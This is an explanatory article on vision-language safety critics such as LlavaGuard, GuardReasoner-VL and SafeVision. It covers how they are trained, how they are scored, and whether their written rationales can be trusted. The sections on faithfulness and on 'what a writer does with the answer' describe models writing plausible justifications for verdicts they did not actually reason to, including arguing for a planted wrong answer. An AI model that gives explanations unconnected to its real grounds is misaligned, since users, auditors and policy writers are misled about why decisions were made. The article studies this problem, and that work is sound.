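# Vision-language models as safety critics: training them to explain harm judgements, and how far the explanations can be trusted

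## What does a vision-language safety critic do, and why ask it to explain itself?

A vision-language safety critic is an AI model that judges an image, often together with some text, against a written policy, and then explains its judgement. Platforms can use these models to moderate uploads, and developers of image generators can use them to check their systems' output. Researchers also run them over large image collections to find material that should not be there.

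Take a photograph of a soldier holding a rifle. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, use it as an example for their family of open safety critics. Their policy is ordinary text that goes into the model along with the image. It has nine categories of content, and under each one a list of what an image should not contain and a list of what it can. The weapons category rules out illegal weapons shown with the intent to promote violence, and it allows "weapons used in a legal and safe context". The answer for the soldier has three fields. The verdict is safe, and the category is weapons or substance abuse. The last field is the rationale, a short paragraph which describes a soldier in what looks like a controlled environment, "possibly a checkpoint or a patrol area", finds no sign that the image promotes violence, and concludes that it breaks no rule. (A larger model wrote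 this particular paragraph as training material, but LlavaGuard learns to produce the same three fields.)

The first field alone would have been enough to block or pass the picture. The paragraph is worth having only if it serves some other purpose, and whether it can depends partly on how the model produces it.

### How a picture becomes a paragraph

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A vision-language model is a language model with two extra parts that turn an image into vectors of the same kind.

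One of these is the image encoder. In the common design described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder cuts the picture into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square into a vector. It then updates each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of dark metal can come to encode that the metal is part of a rifle.

The other part is the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's own vectors. It can be as simple as a single matrix, as in LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). There the language model receives H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and W is a matrix learned in training. Qwen3-VL, a newer open model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), instead uses a small two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of image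 vectors into one. After this step, the image vectors sit in the language model's input like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

The language model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, x₃ … is therefore a product:

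p(answer | image, prompt) = p(x₁ | image, prompt) × p(x₂ | image, prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

LlavaGuard outputs its verdict before its rationale, so "safe" is already part of the model's input when it generates the first word about the soldier, and the rationale cannot influence the verdict. The model also only has to produce a likely next token at each step. After "a soldier with a rifle at a", a token may be likely because of the picture or because of the many sentences about soldiers in the training text.

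A model trained only on raw text learns to continue text, not necessarily to do what a user asks. Developers teach it to follow requests through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that pair a request with a good answer. Liu and colleagues did this for images when they built LLaVA. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of photographs and the coordinates of the objects in them, but not the photographs, and had it write 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning. They first trained the projector alone on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained the projector and the language model together on GPT-4's examples, leaving the image encoder unchanged. In both stages, they calculated the training error only on the answer tokens.

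A safety critic goes through one more round of the same training, in which each request contains a policy and an image, and each answer contains a verdict, a category and a rationale.

### From skin detectors to guards that return a label

Automatic image filters are much older than vision-language models. Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler (1996), in *Finding Naked People*, built a detector that marked image regions with the colour and texture of skin, then checked whether those regions could fit together as a human body. Cruder filters measured only the share of pixels that looked like skin. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, list problems with that approach, including lighting, differences in skin colour, and people in bikinis.

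Neural networks took over in the 2010s. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* describes a well-known classifier that Yahoo released in 2016, which has about six million parameters and sorts images into safe and not safe for work. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), such classifiers usually consist of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a vector, and a small component called the head, which assigns the vector to a class. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion checks images against 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex". A classifier called Q16 covers a wider range of content and compares the image's vector with two learned vectors, one for morally positive images and one for negative. Qu and colleagues assembled about 10,000 labelled images in 11 categories of unsafe content and tested five of these classifiers on them, most of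 which covered only a few of the categories.

Classifiers also handle context poorly. Riccio and colleagues ran three public classifiers on 143 artworks that contained nudity and had been censored by social media platforms. The study counted every artwork as safe, which some platforms would dispute. By that standard, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the artworks. The most lenient classifier was no better at telling art from pornography, and it also let through more than a quarter of the pornographic images in a comparison set.

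A classifier like this doesn't take a written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples according to their rules, and the classifier learns to separate those that break the rules from those that don't. If the rules change, it has to be trained again. Our soldier would pass a nudity filter, but for a reason unrelated to weapons.

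Guards made from instruction-tuned models take the rules as input. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model to check human-AI conversations that involve an image. The prompt lists 13 hazard categories, from violent crimes to election misinformation. During training, the team randomly dropped categories that an example did not violate, so that the model would learn to consider only those listed. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories, and gives no reason. This label-only guard is a useful baseline for guards that also explain their judgements.

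### Scoring the verdicts

Fleck and colleagues tested their 1996 detector on 138 images of naked people and 1,401 other images. Based on their percentages, it flagged about 120 images, of which about 72 showed naked people and about 48 did not.

- Precision is the share of flagged images that deserved it: 72 of 120, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of the images that deserved flagging which the detector caught: 72 of 138, or 52%.
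- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 56%. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of unsafe images flagged (52%) and the share of safe images passed (1,353 of 1,401, or 97%). Here it is 74%.

The detector's ordinary accuracy, the share of all images it got right, would be 93%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 91% on the same images. The balanced accuracy of a detector that never flags anything would be 50%, which is why researchers on safety critics tend to prefer that measure. Helff and colleagues found that two modern nudity filters had balanced accuracies of 50.4% and 51.2% on their broader test set, because the filters passed nearly everything that was not nudity.

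Scores also depend heavily on the test. The table lists the 1996 detector alongside three tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision. In the first two, Chi and colleagues used Meta's internal test set to check either the user's prompt or the assistant's response. In the last, Helff and colleagues gave the guard single images and their own policy. Where a source does not report F1 or balanced accuracy, the table gives a value calculated from its other numbers.

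| Guard and test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 nudity detector | 60% | 52% | 56% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | 89% | 62% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses | 96% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, single images | 100% | 0.6% | 1% | 50% |

The guard in the last row flagged almost nothing. Its precision is perfect because the few images it flagged were all unsafe, but it is useless as a filter for that test set. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Meta built the guard for conversations and worded all 13 of its categories as descriptions of harmful responses, not harmful images. But *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), a separate comparison, also placed it among the least accurate models at detecting nudity in photographs.

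All these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. When three researchers labelled the images for *UnsafeBench*, their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A verdict can count as wrong just because reasonable people read the picture differently, and in those cases the reason behind it is especially worth knowing.

### Who wants a reason, and for what

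Auditors have the most obvious use for an explanation. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard over ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million images, and it rated about 20,000 of them unsafe. An auditor deciding what to do with those images needs to know why the model flagged each one. A category such as "weapons" gives part of the reason, but it does not distinguish a soldier on patrol from a man threatening a shopkeeper.

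Explanations might help moderators, who review flagged content one item at a time, work faster. The evidence for this is modest and comes from text. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations cut professional social media moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference to their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. They could easily ignore a free-form paragraph about a soldier too.

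Users whose posts are removed can be legally entitled to a reason. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's content must provide a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (quoted from Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). If the service relies on its own terms and conditions, *Article 17* requires it to identify the term and explain why the content is incompatible with it. The service must also disclose any use of automated means in the decision. A verdict with a category can, at best, identify the term. A rationale is the natural candidate for the explanation, but if the stated reason played no part in the decision, a user who appeals against it will not be addressing the actual grounds.

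Policy writers want a model's reasons so that they can fix the policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for this. Experts write a policy and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its label, look for ambiguity in the policy's wording, revise it and repeat the process. Suppose a model rated the soldier unsafe and gave "armed conflict" as its reason. The writers would learn that "legal and safe context" doesn't make clear how to label soldiers on patrol, provided that the stated reason did influence the label.

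Helff and colleagues also hope that training on good rationales will teach the model the correct reasoning and so give it a finer understanding of safety. This is an empirical claim about accuracy, and it could be false even if every auditor found the rationales helpful.

Asking a critic for reasons also has drawbacks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that reason from a policy before giving a verdict, although OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as text-only. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The company uses a related internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to check the output of its image and video generators. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower review. In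 May 2026, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* still listed both classifiers and reasoning models.

### Four ways for a reason to fail

Everyone on that list needs something slightly different from a rationale, so "a good explanation" is too vague a description. Four properties need separate names, because a rationale can lack any one of them even when the verdict is right. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws one of the distinctions, between rationales that contain visual facts the image does not support and rationales that get the facts right but misinterpret what they mean for safety. The soldier photograph can illustrate all four properties, with "safe" as the correct verdict each time.

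A rationale is *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing. "The image is safe because the soldier is standing up" is not plausible, even if he is standing up. It could still accurately describe how the model reached its judgement, because the model might have relied on posture if standing figures appeared mostly in the safe images of its training set.

A rationale is *grounded* if its statements about the image are true. Suppose the critic writes that the soldier stands beside an ambulance with his rifle pointed at the ground, but the image shows no ambulance. The verdict is still right and the rationale still sounds sensible, perhaps more so because of the extra detail, so a reader who can't see the image will not notice the error. The rationale that Helff and colleagues print contains a borderline case, the "possibly" before the checkpoint, and a grader must decide whether such a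 guess counts as a statement.

To be *policy-correct*, a rationale must apply the right rule to the content in the right way. "The policy permits all pictures of weapons" gives the right answer for the soldier and would give the same answer for a militia posing with illegal guns. Even the printed rationale is a little loose here. It treats a law enforcement or military operation as something the policy exempts, whereas the rule exempts weapons in a legal and safe context with no indication of violence. The difference does not matter for a soldier at a checkpoint. It would matter a great deal for a photograph of soldiers firing into a crowd. (Wang and colleagues measure something close to this property, but they compare the rationale with the dataset's own labels for the kind of harm rather than with the text of a policy.)

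Finally, a rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the model's verdict. A rationale can pass every check so far and still be unfaithful. It might correctly describe the soldier and the calm setting, cite the weapons rule and apply it properly, even though the model had learned to answer "safe" whenever it saw a background of bare hills, because nearly all its training images of bare hills were harmless. Nobody could discover this by comparing the rationale with the photograph and the policy. They would have to change the picture and run the model again. If they added a hostage in front of the rifle and kept the hills, this model would still answer "safe".

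## Where do the training rationales come from?

A critic learns to explain its verdicts by imitating examples, so it needs thousands of training images with a reason already attached. People seldom write those reasons. An annotator can give a verdict in a moment, but the soldier's rationale is about 80 words long. If every rationale in LlavaGuard's dataset were that long, they would total more than 400,000 words, and many would need rewriting whenever the policy changed. Helff and colleagues decided against human-written rationales because they take too long to produce and make a dataset hard to expand. Like most developers of such critics, they had a larger model write the reasons, and they told it the right answer first.

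### Building LlavaGuard's dataset

The team started with the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of pictures made for studying moral and emotional reactions. Most of the pictures show violence or hate, and hardly any show sexual content, so the team added images from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100, at different levels of severity.

The policy's nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. A tenth label covers images unrelated to any of these, which are always safe. A category's "should not" and "can" lists can conflict. Under disasters, for example, an image should not show people who have died or suffered harm, but it can be respectful news coverage. A press photograph of a flood victim fits both descriptions, so the annotator has to decide which rule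 applies.

Annotators gave each image a category and one of four ratings: highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe or generally safe. The critic only has to learn to tell safe images from unsafe ones, but the finer ratings let the team test it separately on borderline images.

A critic trained on a single policy could memorise which pictures are unsafe and ignore the policy text. To prevent this, Helff and colleagues added samples that pair an image annotators had rated unsafe with an edited policy. The edit states that the image's category no longer counts as a violation, and the verdict is changed to safe. Since the same picture appears with opposite verdicts, the critic has to read the policy to tell the two cases apart. Helff and colleagues call these samples policy exceptions, and later score critics partly on how many they judge correctly.

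In other samples they switched off up to three categories that the image did not violate, and left the verdict unchanged. Without these samples, a critic could learn that any statement about an exempt category means "safe".

The finished dataset has 5,466 samples, 3,242 safe and 2,224 unsafe. The team used 4,571 for training, 71 for checks during development and 824 for the final test, and kept every test image out of the training set. They also repeated some unsafe training samples to even out the two verdicts, which brought the training set to 5,592. (The paper also gives 3,242 as the number of samples that use the default policy. That may be a coincidence or a slip, so it is hard to be sure how many samples have an edited policy.)

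### A form with one blank

Helff and colleagues use Llava-34B, a vision-language model several times larger than the critics it helps to train, to write synthetic reasons they call guided rationales. For a sample under the default policy, Llava-34B receives the image, the full policy and the critic's answer form, with the verdict and category already filled in from the human labels. It writes only the rationale, and is instructed to justify the verdict by referring to the category's guidelines.

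The team handles policy exceptions differently, because it found that Llava-34B gave inconsistent output in these cases when it received the full policy. Instead, the model gets only the image and the category name, and describes in two sentences how they relate. The team then appends a fixed ending explaining that the policy exempts this category, so the image is safe.

One published example shows a person holding a bottle of alcohol, which the annotators rated unsafe. The table follows this example through both routes. The description in the last column is made up for illustration, because the paper prints only the default rationale for this image.

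| | Default policy | Category declared exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Unsafe | Safe |
| Category | Weapons or substance abuse | Weapons or substance abuse |
| Llava-34B receives | Image, full policy, form with verdict and category | Image, name of the category |
| Llava-34B writes | The person holds a bottle of alcohol; the content promotes drinking and has no educational purpose, so it violates the policy | The person holds a bottle of alcohol, which is a regulated substance |
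| The team appends | Nothing | The policy exempts this category, so the image is safe |

The soldier could not take the second route, because an exception needs an image that starts out unsafe.

The fixed ending always applies the edited policy correctly, but only because it is always the same sentence. A critic can learn to reproduce it from the picture's category alone.

The policy forbids the consumption of illegal drugs and content that promotes alcohol use, but it has no rule against showing a person with a drink. The default rationale first asserts that the picture promotes drinking, without pointing to anything that does so, and then treats the drinking itself as the violation. The other unsafe example has a similar problem. It shows a couple in public, one with a hand on the other's buttocks, and the policy forbids "sexually explicit" content. The rationale calls the gesture suggestive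 and potentially offensive, which falls short of explicit. In both cases the form already contained the label "unsafe", and the writer produced a justification for it. Two examples can't show how common this is, although the paper presents them as high-quality.

Human supervision of the training data covered the verdicts and categories. It did not extend to the rationales, as Helff and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. The annotators also worked mostly from the default policy, so the verdicts for policy exceptions follow from a mechanical flip, and no person looked at the image again with the edited rules in hand. (Three colleagues did later judge a sample of the trained critic's answers, rationales included, but that is a check on the product, not on the training material.)

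### More reasons, fewer people

LlavaGuard's dataset is small by current standards. For *GuardReasoner-VL*, a critic that reasons before giving its verdict, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 123,096 samples with 631,795 reasoning steps, about five per sample. Just over half of the samples are text only, 37% pair an image with text, and 11% (13,267) are images alone. The image-only samples come from existing collections such as UnsafeBench and Hateful Memes, a widely used set of memes released by Facebook.

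GPT-4o wrote all the steps. Its prompt includes the correct labels, with instructions to reach a result consistent with them, leave them out of the response, and divide the reasoning into the smallest possible steps. The text therefore reads as if GPT-4o were working towards a conclusion, although it had the conclusion from the start. A LlavaGuard rationale, by contrast, appears after the verdict, so a reader can see that the verdict came first.

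GPT-4o also has to judge whether the user's request and the AI assistant's response are harmful without a written policy or a definition of "harmful" in the prompt. Its reasoning steps can therefore draw on a general sense of harm, but a student model can't learn from them how to apply a particular rule.

In *SafeVision*, another image guard that can explain its verdicts, even the training labels come from models. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) searched a large web collection with a classifier trained on unsafe images they had gathered by hand. They then showed each candidate image to four vision-language models, along with the definition of a category, and kept it only if all four placed it in that category. This probably removes many bad labels, but also many borderline images, where a good explanation would be most useful.

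Xu and colleagues criticise LlavaGuard's dataset for its size and for having only one question and answer per image. They argue that training on such limited data makes a model worse at understanding images in general and at following policies. Their training set has six question-answer pairs per image, with varying amounts of guidance in the questions.

The rationales that took the least work to produce are in the template version of *SAFECOT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *SAFECOT* trained models to refuse dangerous requests rather than to act as critics, but the models had to give a reason before refusing. For the template version, Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta, wrote a few stock reasons for each type of risk without seeing any of the training images. During training, each unsafe image received a random reason for its type, so the reason could be grounded in the image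 only by chance. One stock reason for physical harm is that the image shows activities like improper use of hazardous equipment, but the physical harm images include a storeroom full of chemical containers and a collage of scarred arms, and nobody in either picture is using equipment.

In the other version, Llama 3.2 saw the image and the user's question, and had to explain why they might cause a given type of harm. These explanations do describe the picture, but some give far-fetched reasons for the harm label. For a still of a blood-covered monster from the film *Gremlins*, Llama 3.2 recommended evacuating the area and seeking medical attention for anyone in contact with the creature. For a sheet of 30 portraits of bearded men, labelled as a privacy harm, it warned about facial recognition.

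Ma, Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with models trained on bare refusals. Their test, MSSBench, pairs each of 300 harmless-looking questions with two images, one that makes the question safe to answer and one that makes it dangerous. A model that refuses everything scores 50%. The table gives accuracy as judged by another language model.

| Model | Bare refusals | Template reasons | Reasons written from the image |
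| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 50.0% | 59.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 53.2% | 59.9% | 62.7% |
| SmolVLM | 50.4% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 53.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Rationales written from the image worked better than those written without it in three of the four models. But rationales written without the image still raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points over refusals alone, and they worked better for SmolVLM. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than accurate descriptions, such as the name of the risk or the extra text before the refusal. A developer who sees accuracy rise after adding rationales can't conclude that the rationales were true.

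Adding human reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because they may not review the rationales. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025), human experts and GPT-4o filtered the training examples, each of which combined two images with a question. A large vision-language model then wrote the safety reasoning. The paper describes filtering only the images and questions, not the reasoning.

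### Explanations that people wrote or checked

Human explanations do exist for hateful memes. Researchers have had more reason to pay for these explanations because a meme's meaning often depends on background knowledge that a caption would leave out.

*Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) introduced HatReD, a dataset of 3,304 human-written reasons why 3,228 memes are hateful. Some memes need more than one reason because they attack more than one group. One meme pairs a picture of Anne Frank with a joke about the smell of gas. To explain it, an annotator has to recognise her and connect the joke to the Holocaust. Hee and colleagues ran the images through a Google tool that identifies people and places, and encouraged the annotators to look up anything unfamiliar.

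The four annotators began with four trial rounds. In each round they wrote reasons for 20 memes apiece, rated one another's work and discussed the poorly rated reasons. In the final check, which covered 1,200 memes, each reason was rated by the three annotators who hadn't written it. Relevance averaged 4.81 out of 5, and all three raters gave the same relevance score 81% of the time. These are good results, but the raters had also written the reasons and had spent four rounds converging on a shared idea of a good one.

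HatReD's reasons also differ from LlavaGuard's rationales in form, averaging under 14 words and following one of two sentence patterns. The dataset contains no harmless memes, so it has no examples of how to explain that something is safe. Its human annotators knew the answer too, since they saw what kind of group the meme attacked and how before they wrote the reason. *Learn Before You Judge*, a September 2026 paper on explaining hateful memes, still relies on HatReD as the human reference.

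*SAFE-MEME* (2024) describes a dataset that includes benign memes. Three annotators with experience in content moderation explained each meme through a series of questions and answers that bring out its context.

In other datasets, people edit or inspect machine-written rationales. For the dataset in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o received a post and its category and drafted a rationale as a list of short phrases, 30 words at most. Human reviewers then corrected the wording and the targets of the attack. This is a stronger check than rating a sample, because it changes the training data itself, but it is feasible only because the rationales are so short.

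Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, needed longer texts, so they gave GPT-4.1 the correct labels and had it write step-by-step reasoning for English hateful memes and Arabic propaganda memes. Annotators then rated 200 of these texts from each dataset on four scales, with three annotators per text. Average scores ranged from 4.28 to 4.67 out of 5. The scale called "faithfulness" measures whether the reasoning rests on observable content, which is groundedness as defined earlier. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that such scores measure the quality of the texts as training material, not how a model actually reasons.

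### What a writer does with the answer

Nearly all the people and models described so far had the safety label before they wrote a rationale. Suppose an annotator mistakenly labels the image of the soldier unsafe. Llava-34B then receives a form that contains "unsafe" and a request to justify that label. It may well cite a visible weapon and a threatening atmosphere, and the student model will learn from that rationale as if it were a good one.

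Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tested for this tendency in text. They gave a small language model multiple-choice questions with a randomly chosen wrong answer in the prompt in place of the correct one, then let it reason to its own conclusion. The model ended on the planted answer in 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. In one case, the researchers had replaced the correct answer, C, with A, and the model argued for A and ruled out the other options.

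Some of those matches would happen by chance. If a model is right with probability a and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other C − 1 options, it picks a given wrong option with probability (1 − a)/(C − 1), which is about 13% for the science questions and 14% for biology. A comparison model with no answer in its prompt matched at close to its own chance rate on both, so most of the matches came from the planted answer.

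The samples are small, and the model has only 1.7 billion parameters. A 34-billion-parameter writer might justify wrong answers less often, but its justifications might also be more convincing. The experiment would be easy to repeat with guided rationales by entering the opposite verdict on a few hundred forms and counting how often the writer justifies it.

It is less clear whether students pick up the habit. Ma, Zhu and colleagues argue that they do. In their experiment, a student whose teacher could see the correct answer improved only from 29.3% to 30.3% on the science questions, while a student whose teacher had no answer in the prompt reached 51.0%. The small gain does not show that the first student learned to justify. The training method also differed from LlavaGuard's. The student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied a target for each token, whereas a LlavaGuard critic imitates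 finished rationales.

Helff and colleagues answer this worry by saying that the alternative was worse. When a model had only the image and the policy, its rationales were often incoherent or ignored the policy entirely. Their evidence is four unsafe images, each judged under the default policy and again under one that permits the content. An untuned Llava model described the images well enough, but its reasons did not use the guidelines, and its verdicts mostly stayed the same when the policy changed. They do not report how often this happened. Still, an untuned 7-billion-parameter model missed 71% of the unsafe images in their test, and a model that misses an unsafe image will presumably explain why it is safe.

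*Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023), a study of text tasks, reports that a model given the label wrote better rationales than one that had to produce the label and rationale together. The second model's rationales often repeated words and made no sense. But without an extra training constraint, even the model given the label sometimes wrote the same explanation for two different labels.

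*Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) takes a middle way with toxic text. The teacher judges each example without seeing the human label. If its verdict matches the label, the student trains on both the label and the rationale. Otherwise, the student trains on the label alone. The training set therefore contains no rationales for answers the teacher was given. However, it also lacks rationales for the hardest examples, which the teacher gets wrong. With a teacher as weak as the untuned Llava model, these would include most of the unsafe images.

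Guided rationales keep those hard cases, but they can't be used to check the labels. This is a particular concern for the GuardReasoner-VL corpus, which draws on UnsafeBench, where the three annotators agreed only moderately. GPT-4o wrote its reasoning steps to support whichever label the dataset gave, and the training data doesn't show the student model which cases were disputed.

What a student model learns from such a writer also depends on the order of its output. In *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small text models, the student writes its rationale before its answer. LlavaGuard writes its verdict first, which can't guarantee a faithful rationale. By design, its critic learns to write a reason that fits the image, the policy and the verdict it has already given, which is the same task that Llava-34B had under the default policy.

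GPT-4o knew the correct labels when it wrote the training rationales for GuardReasoner-VL. The student model trained on those rationales has a harder task, because it must write its reasoning before reaching a verdict, without being given the label. When an image is ambiguous, GPT-4o can use the label to steer its reasoning from the first step.

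## How is the model taught to give a verdict and a reason?

A safety critic first goes through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on finished answers like the ones described above and makes it more likely to produce the same text for the same input. LlavaGuard's training ends there. GuardReasoner-VL then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a formula scores them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of the rationale, but the reinforcement learning score does not depend on what the rationale says.

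### The supervised loss

A training example has an input x, which contains the policy, the image and any accompanying text, and a target answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position in the answer, the model receives the input and the correct earlier tokens, and gives a probability to the correct next one. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer tokens only.

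A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a 100% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total.

Leaving the input out of the loss is called masking the prompt. The model still uses the policy to predict the answer, but isn't trained to generate it. LlavaGuard's policy is several hundred words long, so without a mask most of the loss would come from text that barely changes between examples.

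Even with the mask, the verdict accounts for very little of the loss. Suppose the verdict takes one token and the rationale ninety, ignoring the category and the formatting. The verdict is then one of the 91 terms in the loss, or 1.1%. If training raises the probability of the correct verdict from 50% to 90%, the loss falls by 0.59. It would fall by the same amount if each rationale token became 0.7% more likely, which a model can achieve by learning stock phrases such as "the image shows".

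A critic can still learn to judge despite this imbalance. Once it has learned the stock phrases, they add almost nothing to the loss, while a confidently wrong verdict adds a lot. Helff and colleagues describe no correction for the imbalance, but LlavaGuard still became much more accurate than the model it started from.

Xu and colleagues do correct for it in SafeVision. They multiply each token's loss by a weight, higher for the tokens that state the verdict, and divide the total by the sum of the weights. In the example above, a weight of 10 on the verdict would give it 10% of the total weight, and a weight of 90 would give it half. As the verdict's weight increased relative to the rest of the answer, SafeVision's accuracy first rose, then fell. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, with the model learning the verdict at the expense of the rest of the answer.

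They also changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that each category name is a single token. This cut training time by 19% and raised accuracy slightly.

SafeVision first goes through ordinary fine-tuning, using a low-rank method that trains only small added matrices. The weighted loss is applied in a separate stage after that. In the last stage, direct preference optimization, the model trains on pairs of answers to images it had misjudged. Each pair contains the model's mistaken answer and a corrected version, and training makes the corrected version more likely relative to the mistaken one.

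A third way to give the verdict more influence is to ask for it on its own. Some of SafeVision's six questions per image require only a verdict or a category as the answer. In a trial with 2,000 training images, accuracy was 62.7% when the model trained only on the question asking for a result and an explanation under the policy, and 80.0% when it trained on all seven candidate questions. Removing the question that asked only why the image was harmful made almost no difference (79.8%). Removing the one that asked for a summary of the image helped slightly (80.4%), so Xu and colleagues dropped it. More questions also mean more training text per image, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the short answers.

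### Verdict first or reason first

Let v be the verdict and r the rationale. A critic that writes the verdict first generates its answer with probability

p(v | x) × p(r | x, v),

and a critic that writes the reason first generates it with probability

p(r | x) × p(v | x, r).

LlavaGuard gives the rating first, then the category, then the rationale. GuardReasoner-VL first writes its reasoning between two markers, then gives its labels.

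By the rules of probability, either product can describe any combination of verdicts and rationales, but the order determines what the critic can use to reach its verdict. In the verdict-first product, r does not appear in the first factor, so the model has to settle the verdict in the computation that leads up to a single token. In the reason-first product, the verdict can depend on everything the model has written. For example, the model might write that the soldier's rifle points at the ground, then use that sentence when it picks the verdict. It could also ignore its own reasoning, since the second factor also contains the image.

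The order also affects what supervised training teaches, because the model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. LlavaGuard is trained to write rationales only after correct verdicts. It sees no examples of reconsidering a wrong verdict, so when it gives one in use, it will probably write a rationale that supports it. In GuardReasoner-VL's training examples, the label follows reasoning that GPT-4o wrote to support that label, so the model can learn to predict the label from the end of the reasoning without using the picture again. In use, it relies on its own reasoning, which may be wrong. This is one reason to add a stage that trains the model on reasoning it generates itself.

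A verdict-first critic also gives direct access to its confidence. The probability of "unsafe" is available as soon as the model reaches the verdict, so a platform that wants to miss fewer unsafe images can flag everything above 20%, say. For a reason-first critic, the equivalent number is a sum over every rationale the model might have written:

p(v | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(v | x, r).

A developer can't compute that sum exactly, but can estimate it by generating several rationales for the same image and counting the verdicts, which multiplies the computation needed.

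### What the order costs in time

Since models generate text one token at a time, a reason-first critic must finish its reasoning before it gives the verdict. GuardReasoner-VL's 7-billion-parameter version writes about 208 tokens per answer. A verdict-first critic can stop after the verdict. In the ImageNet audit, it could write a rationale only for the 20,000 images it flagged and skip the roughly 1.28 million it passed. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 (a data-centre GPU), or about 27 hours for the whole collection.

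The delay matters most when a guard has to check an AI assistant's reply while the user is receiving it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces a 2-billion-parameter guard for this purpose that outputs only a label. It is about 150 times faster than a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons first. It was also better at detecting harmful replies, although the reasoning guard was better overall at detecting harmful requests.

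SafeVision lets the user choose between a fast mode and an explaining mode. In the fast mode, the printed template contains only the image and the question "What category does the image belong to?", and the model answers with a category. The explaining mode adds the list of categories and their definitions. The model then outputs the category, followed by a reason of under 30 words if the image is not safe. If SafeVision judged the soldier image safe, it would give no reason.

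On a newer H100 GPU, the fast mode takes 0.065 seconds per image and the explaining mode takes 0.313 seconds. Much of the difference comes from the length of the answer. Limiting the output length alone cut the explaining mode's time from 1.753 seconds, before any optimisation, to 0.700 seconds. Both modes average 89.1% accuracy on six test sets that each cover one kind of harm. The explanation comes after the verdict, so it can't improve it, and the written definitions made no difference on average for these familiar categories.

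Another compromise is used by YuFeng-XGuard, a text-only guard from Alibaba that *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. It gives its initial decision in the first token and writes an explanation only on request. This saves time when nobody needs the explanation, but like any verdict-first design, it produces the reason after the decision.

### How well the copying worked

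Helff and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llava-OneVision, an open vision-language model. They trained each on the full training set three times at a learning rate of 0.00002. A run took less than four hours on five A100 GPUs, so a university group could do this kind of training.

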